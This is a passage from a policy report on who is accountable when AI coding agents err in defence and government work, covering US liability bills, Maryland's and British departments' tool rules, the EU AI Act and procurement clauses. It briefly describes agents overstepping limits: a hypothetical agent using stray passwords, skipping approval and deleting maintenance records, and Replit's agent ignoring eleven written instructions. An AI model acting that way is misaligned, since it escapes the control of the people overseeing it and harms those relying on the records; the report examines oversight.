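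The objection that reviewers lack real control is strongest when they face discipline, because it is unfair to punish people for failing to use control they never had. It is a weak reason not to ask them for an explanation, since even a reviewer with no real choice can tell investigators what was on the screen and how long they had to look at it.

Before disciplining a reviewer, the agency should check how many changes that person has refused, and how often someone overruled them. If a reviewer has approved 900 changes in a row, refusing was probably never a practical option, though the agent may have been excellent.

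### Bills in Congress

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt current US law covers agents that act on their own. Members of Congress have proposed bills on reporting and liability, but none has become law.

The bill most relevant to the Pentagon is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward in October 2026. According to Vincent, it would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and past cases of "concerning" behaviour, including actions a model took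 without a prompt. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour after finding it material.

The bill could help explain what happened in the model-update case. A vendor that learned its new version was using stray passwords might have to tell the Pentagon within a week, even if it had no part in the helicopter contract. But the bill would probably not cover the prime contractor, unless it had a very large AI deal of its own. It also wouldn't do much if an employee or official approved a bad script, since a person's poor judgment isn't a fault in the model. As reported, the bill covers security and disclosure but not who pays.

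Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill in June, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), which went to the Armed Services Committee. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists no cosponsors. According to its summary, the reporting rules would apply to contractors on new and existing AI development contracts. Each report would have to cover the affected systems, whether anyone had accessed or altered data, and the steps taken to repair the damage. Such a report would be closer to what an investigator of the helicopter case would need, but the rules would apply there only if maintaining a database with an agent's help counts as AI development.

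Parts of these proposals could become law through the annual defence bill. In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described a similar reporting duty that he had worked on for that bill. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment in June that would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on insider threats. Standalone bills have little time left, because any not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and must be reintroduced.

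The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious proposal on liability. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19 that includes civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed on December 2, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

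The draft could change who pays when a model update leads an agent to skip approval. The injured crew member looks like a third party, but the Army is a less obvious one because the agent was working for the Army's own contractor. The draft would probably matter less if a person had approved the script, because the vendor could argue that the approval, not the model, caused the deletion.

The draft is still some way from becoming law, and it has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.

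Other proposals would also make it easier to sue. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A 2025 bill posted by the Senate Judiciary Committee would treat AI systems as products in liability cases. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who operates such a system for their own commercial use or for use by a third party, which seems to include the prime contractor. Senators from both parties have gone further and called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

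Lawsuits alone may not make the tools much safer. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that relying only on liability after the event is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", particularly because society depends on AI developers to find the risks in their own models. A vendor that expects to be sued over a known fault might test less or keep fewer records of what it finds. For coding agents, that would make accidents harder to explain, and the other kinds of accountability depend on being able to explain them.

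## How do other governments handle the same tools?

The state of Maryland and several British departments have published rules for AI coding tools, and they agree that staff may use only approved products, must keep secrets out of them, and must review the code before it goes live. Few of the rules cover agents that run commands on their own. Most of the leading coding agents come from American companies, so reliance on foreign suppliers is a problem for America's allies but hardly for US agencies.

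### Maryland's list of tools

*AI Governance Card* (Abiola and Maffeo, 2026) sets out the rules for every executive agency in Maryland. They apply to contractors and consultants as well as employees. An agency may add stricter rules but can't drop any.

Maryland rates a coding tool as riskier the more it does on its own. It considers code completion the safest because the developer checks each suggestion as it appears. A chatbot that writes long blocks of code carries limited risk because somebody has to copy the code across. An agent that edits files and runs commands is high risk. Elsewhere, however, the same document rates all coding assistants "Limited Risk" by default. They move to the High tier if staff give them sensitive files, let them run commands without explicit approval, or leave on a setting that lets the vendor train on the data. An agent that asks before every command could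 therefore fall into either tier.

Agencies may use only enterprise or government versions of the tools. Windsurf is the preferred tool, and the state also allows GitHub Copilot and Google AI Studio. Cursor and Google's agent Jules may run only in sandboxes, with the chief information officer's approval. The state bars Cline, another agent, from production work, partly for "lack of managed accountability". An agency that wants a different tool must answer questions about data ownership, storage in the United States and who pays if the code infringes a copyright. The state's Software Review Board then decides whether to allow it.

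A list of product names goes out of date quickly. Maryland gives Copilot's inline suggestions as its example of low autonomy, but engineers at the UK Home Office are using Copilot to try out agentic coding, according to the department's *Use AI tools*. An approval should specify what the tool may do as well as its name.

Developers may not enter personal data, health data or passwords, and must test with invented data. The card tells them to block sensitive folders with files such as .gitignore. This is weak protection because a .gitignore file only keeps those folders out of the repository, and an agent can still read them on the disk.

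Maryland holds developers "100% responsible" for the final code, including developers who work for a contractor. The Pentagon's software guidance puts that responsibility on government officials instead. Abiola and Maffeo compare the developer to a driver using cruise control, who must keep watching the road. The comparison suits code completion better than an agent that works while the developer is away.

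### British departments

The UK Government's *AI Insights*, its central guidance on coding assistants, covers code completion and chat but not agents. It recommends that departments buy business or enterprise contracts, or run open-source models on their own machines, and that at least one other person review every merge into the main branch. The guidance was updated in December 2025 but is already becoming outdated, because it assumes that a team can change assistants by switching a plugin on or off. This is much less true of an agent with its own instruction files and permissions.

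Individual departments set firmer rules. The Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, an engineering standard from March 2026, is mandatory for its software teams. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Coding Assistant Strategy* (2026) is still a draft. The Ministry of Defence has no known public rule specifically for coding tools, so its developers have to work from two general documents: *JSP 740 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the ministry's computers and networks, and *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), its directive on AI.

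| | Maryland | Home Office | Ministry of Justice (draft) | Ministry of Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the tool? | State IT department | The department, through its Technology Register | A central technology office; teams choose from its list | The ministry |
| What may it see? | No personal data or secrets | Restricted data only with explicit approval | Ministry code and data, through approved model services | No ministry information in public tools |
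| What may an agent do alone? | Running commands without approval raises the risk tier | Nothing may reach production without human approval | Teams must review and test code before merging it | No specific public rule |
| Who is accountable? | The developer | The team | The engineers | Named people at several levels |

The Home Office has the most useful rule on records. It requires teams to mark AI-assisted changes, for example with a label in the note that accompanies each change. The Pentagon's record of models may not show which parts of the code the models wrote. However, the Home Office's sample label doesn't name the model, which an investigator would also want to know.

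The Ministry of Justice (2025) announced a governance framework for its engineers in December, but six months later its draft strategy described coding tools as "in active but uncoordinated use", with no agreed list of them. The ministry didn't know how many data exposures had occurred. It wants all use to be on approved tools by March 2027, and it has started with five: GitHub Copilot, Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Kiro.

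Anyone at the ministry who uses a coding agent must load a standard set of prompts meant to keep the agent within security limits. But an agent can ignore prompts, as Replit's agent did with eleven written instructions. The ministry's planned access controls, logging and approved model services should offer more protection.

Britain's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, is more cautious. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that Dave Chismon, one of the centre's technology chiefs, argued in March 2026 that AI-generated code posed intolerable risks for many organizations, although he expected the benefits to drive adoption anyway. The centre has since issued interim advice on sandboxing, monitoring and human oversight of agents. DIGIT reports that formal guidance will replace this advice.

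### Defence ministries

The British Ministry of Defence's acceptable use policy allows defence staff to use only generative AI tools that the ministry provides or authorises. Anyone who breaks the policy may face disciplinary action or a criminal investigation. It also covers contractors who use the ministry's equipment, but a company that writes code on its own computers would normally have to follow the rule only if its contract required it.

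The AI directive applies mainly to AI that the ministry builds or buys for a specific defence need. It excludes common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, when the material they produce carries little risk. A team could reasonably treat a coding agent that drafts a canteen website as an office tool, but not one that writes flight-control software.

Where the directive applies, the level of approval depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. An organization within the ministry can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a department-wide body, and the most serious go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The ministry calls these "ethical" risks, but its ethical principles include reliability and security, so the risk of an agent deleting maintenance records should count.

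The central guidance tells programmers to take "sole responsibility" for their changes. The Ministry of Defence takes nearly the opposite view, that the person operating the system is not solely responsible. Its managers must identify who is responsible for each contribution, such as the quality of the data. This is fairer to a reviewer who did not choose the test data or the number of agents, but somebody must keep the list of names up to date, or everyone will be able to blame someone else.

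Each major organization in the UK Ministry of Defence has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the ministry does not expect its suppliers to appoint one. The ministry therefore has to check the contract, or ask, to find out who at a contractor is responsible for its agent.

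The directive dates from November 2024, before most developers had used an agent. The ministry described it as an "ideal end state" that teams might not yet reach. It promised a review at least every two years, but no newer public version is known.

Canada's published advice is simpler. Under the Department of National Defence's *Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (2025), Copilot is the approved AI and staff may use it only with unclassified data. A companion sheet requires people to review all AI output for accuracy and security. The department's examples are office tasks such as drafting reports and translating documents, so the advice gives developers little help in working out which commands an agent may run.

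Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government took effect in September 2024. It required agencies to name accountable officials, but exempted the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. Those officials answered for their agency's compliance with the policy, not for particular changes to code. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to organizations on agents is stricter than the British departments' rules, since it would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now. But the advice does not by itself approve or prohibit a product.

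### The European Union's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. If a company supplies a coding agent solely for missile software, the limits on that agent have to come from national rules and the contract.

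Most commercial agents also have civil customers. A vendor that sells the same agent to banks and armies has to comply with the Act for that product, but an army may still use it for defence work under the exclusion. If a contractor builds an agent only for military use and a civilian agency later uses it to maintain a tax website, the agent then comes under the Act, and the agency has to make sure that it complies.

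The EU AI Act may not change much for coding agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems, but most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" ones. These are safety components of regulated products, certain regulated products, and systems intended for listed areas such as justice and education. An agent that maintains a tax website would not normally be high-risk. If it wrote a program that decides university admissions, that program could be high-risk even though the agent was not. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

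Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, but those duties don't cover which credentials an agency should give an agent. European civilian agencies therefore also depend heavily on their contracts.

### Relying on American vendors

Maryland prohibits coding assistants from companies based outside the United States. Abiola and Maffeo name Mistral, which is French, and Qwen, which is Chinese, and attribute the ban to the state's requirements for controlling physical access. Maryland can still choose from most of the leading products. All five tools on the British justice ministry's list come from American companies, so a similar ban on foreign vendors would rule out every one of them.

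The ministry recognises the danger of relying on one vendor and responds by approving several. That helps if one company raises its prices or fails, but not if the US government restricts them all. The draft strategy is dated June 12, 2026, the day US export controls took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market. A British team could have switched to an older Anthropic model, but a broader order could have affected all five tools.

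By 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence had a directive that recommends checking whether foreign export controls on data, algorithms or models would limit the ministry's freedom to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate an AI system. The Responsible AI Senior Officer must also be satisfied that any AI developed abroad meets British policy.

The ministry requires assurance about the origin of all the data used to train and test an AI system. This is difficult to get for a closed commercial model, because few vendors fully disclose where their data comes from. Teams can depart from a requirement they can't meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. Such departures would probably be routine for a commercial coding agent.

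Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how a foreign vendor's usage policy could conflict with British operational needs, much as Anthropic's did with the Pentagon's. Britain would probably have less influence over an American vendor than the Pentagon does, because it is a smaller customer.

An open-weight model on a government's own computers would be a sensible fallback here too. Allies could also share the work of checking foreign models. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence was supporting a NATO board's work on a certification standard for responsible AI. A common standard might save each country from asking the same vendor for the same evidence, and give allies more bargaining power when they ask for it.

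### Writing oversight into a tender

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) argues that public bodies often endorse human oversight in principle but leave the details to the vendor. It recommends turning each principle into a tender requirement, then into a contract clause that the buyer can test before accepting the system.

In their example, a case-handling system must let an official override every AI recommendation and must log both the recommendation and the final decision. That wording would not be enough for a coding agent, because a deletion command may take effect before anyone can override it. A tender for an agent should list the actions that need prior approval and require a way to stop the agent mid-task.

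Abbasi and colleagues also want contracts to cover the logging of model versions, notice of changes in behaviour and approval of model updates. A large American vendor may refuse to let one foreign ministry hold up an update. The ministry could instead ask to stay on the old version for a few months while it tests the new one.

Their most practical suggestion is to have representative users try out the controls before the agency accepts the product. Reviewers may have formal oversight but be unable to exercise it because the screen is confusing or they have too little time. An agency could give its reviewers a realistic batch of an agent's changes, include one that deletes live records, and see whether they notice and can refuse it. The proposal is conceptual and includes no data from real tenders, so it is not yet known how much such clauses would help. But the test would be cheap, and an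 agency could run it before signing a contract for any of the tools on these lists.
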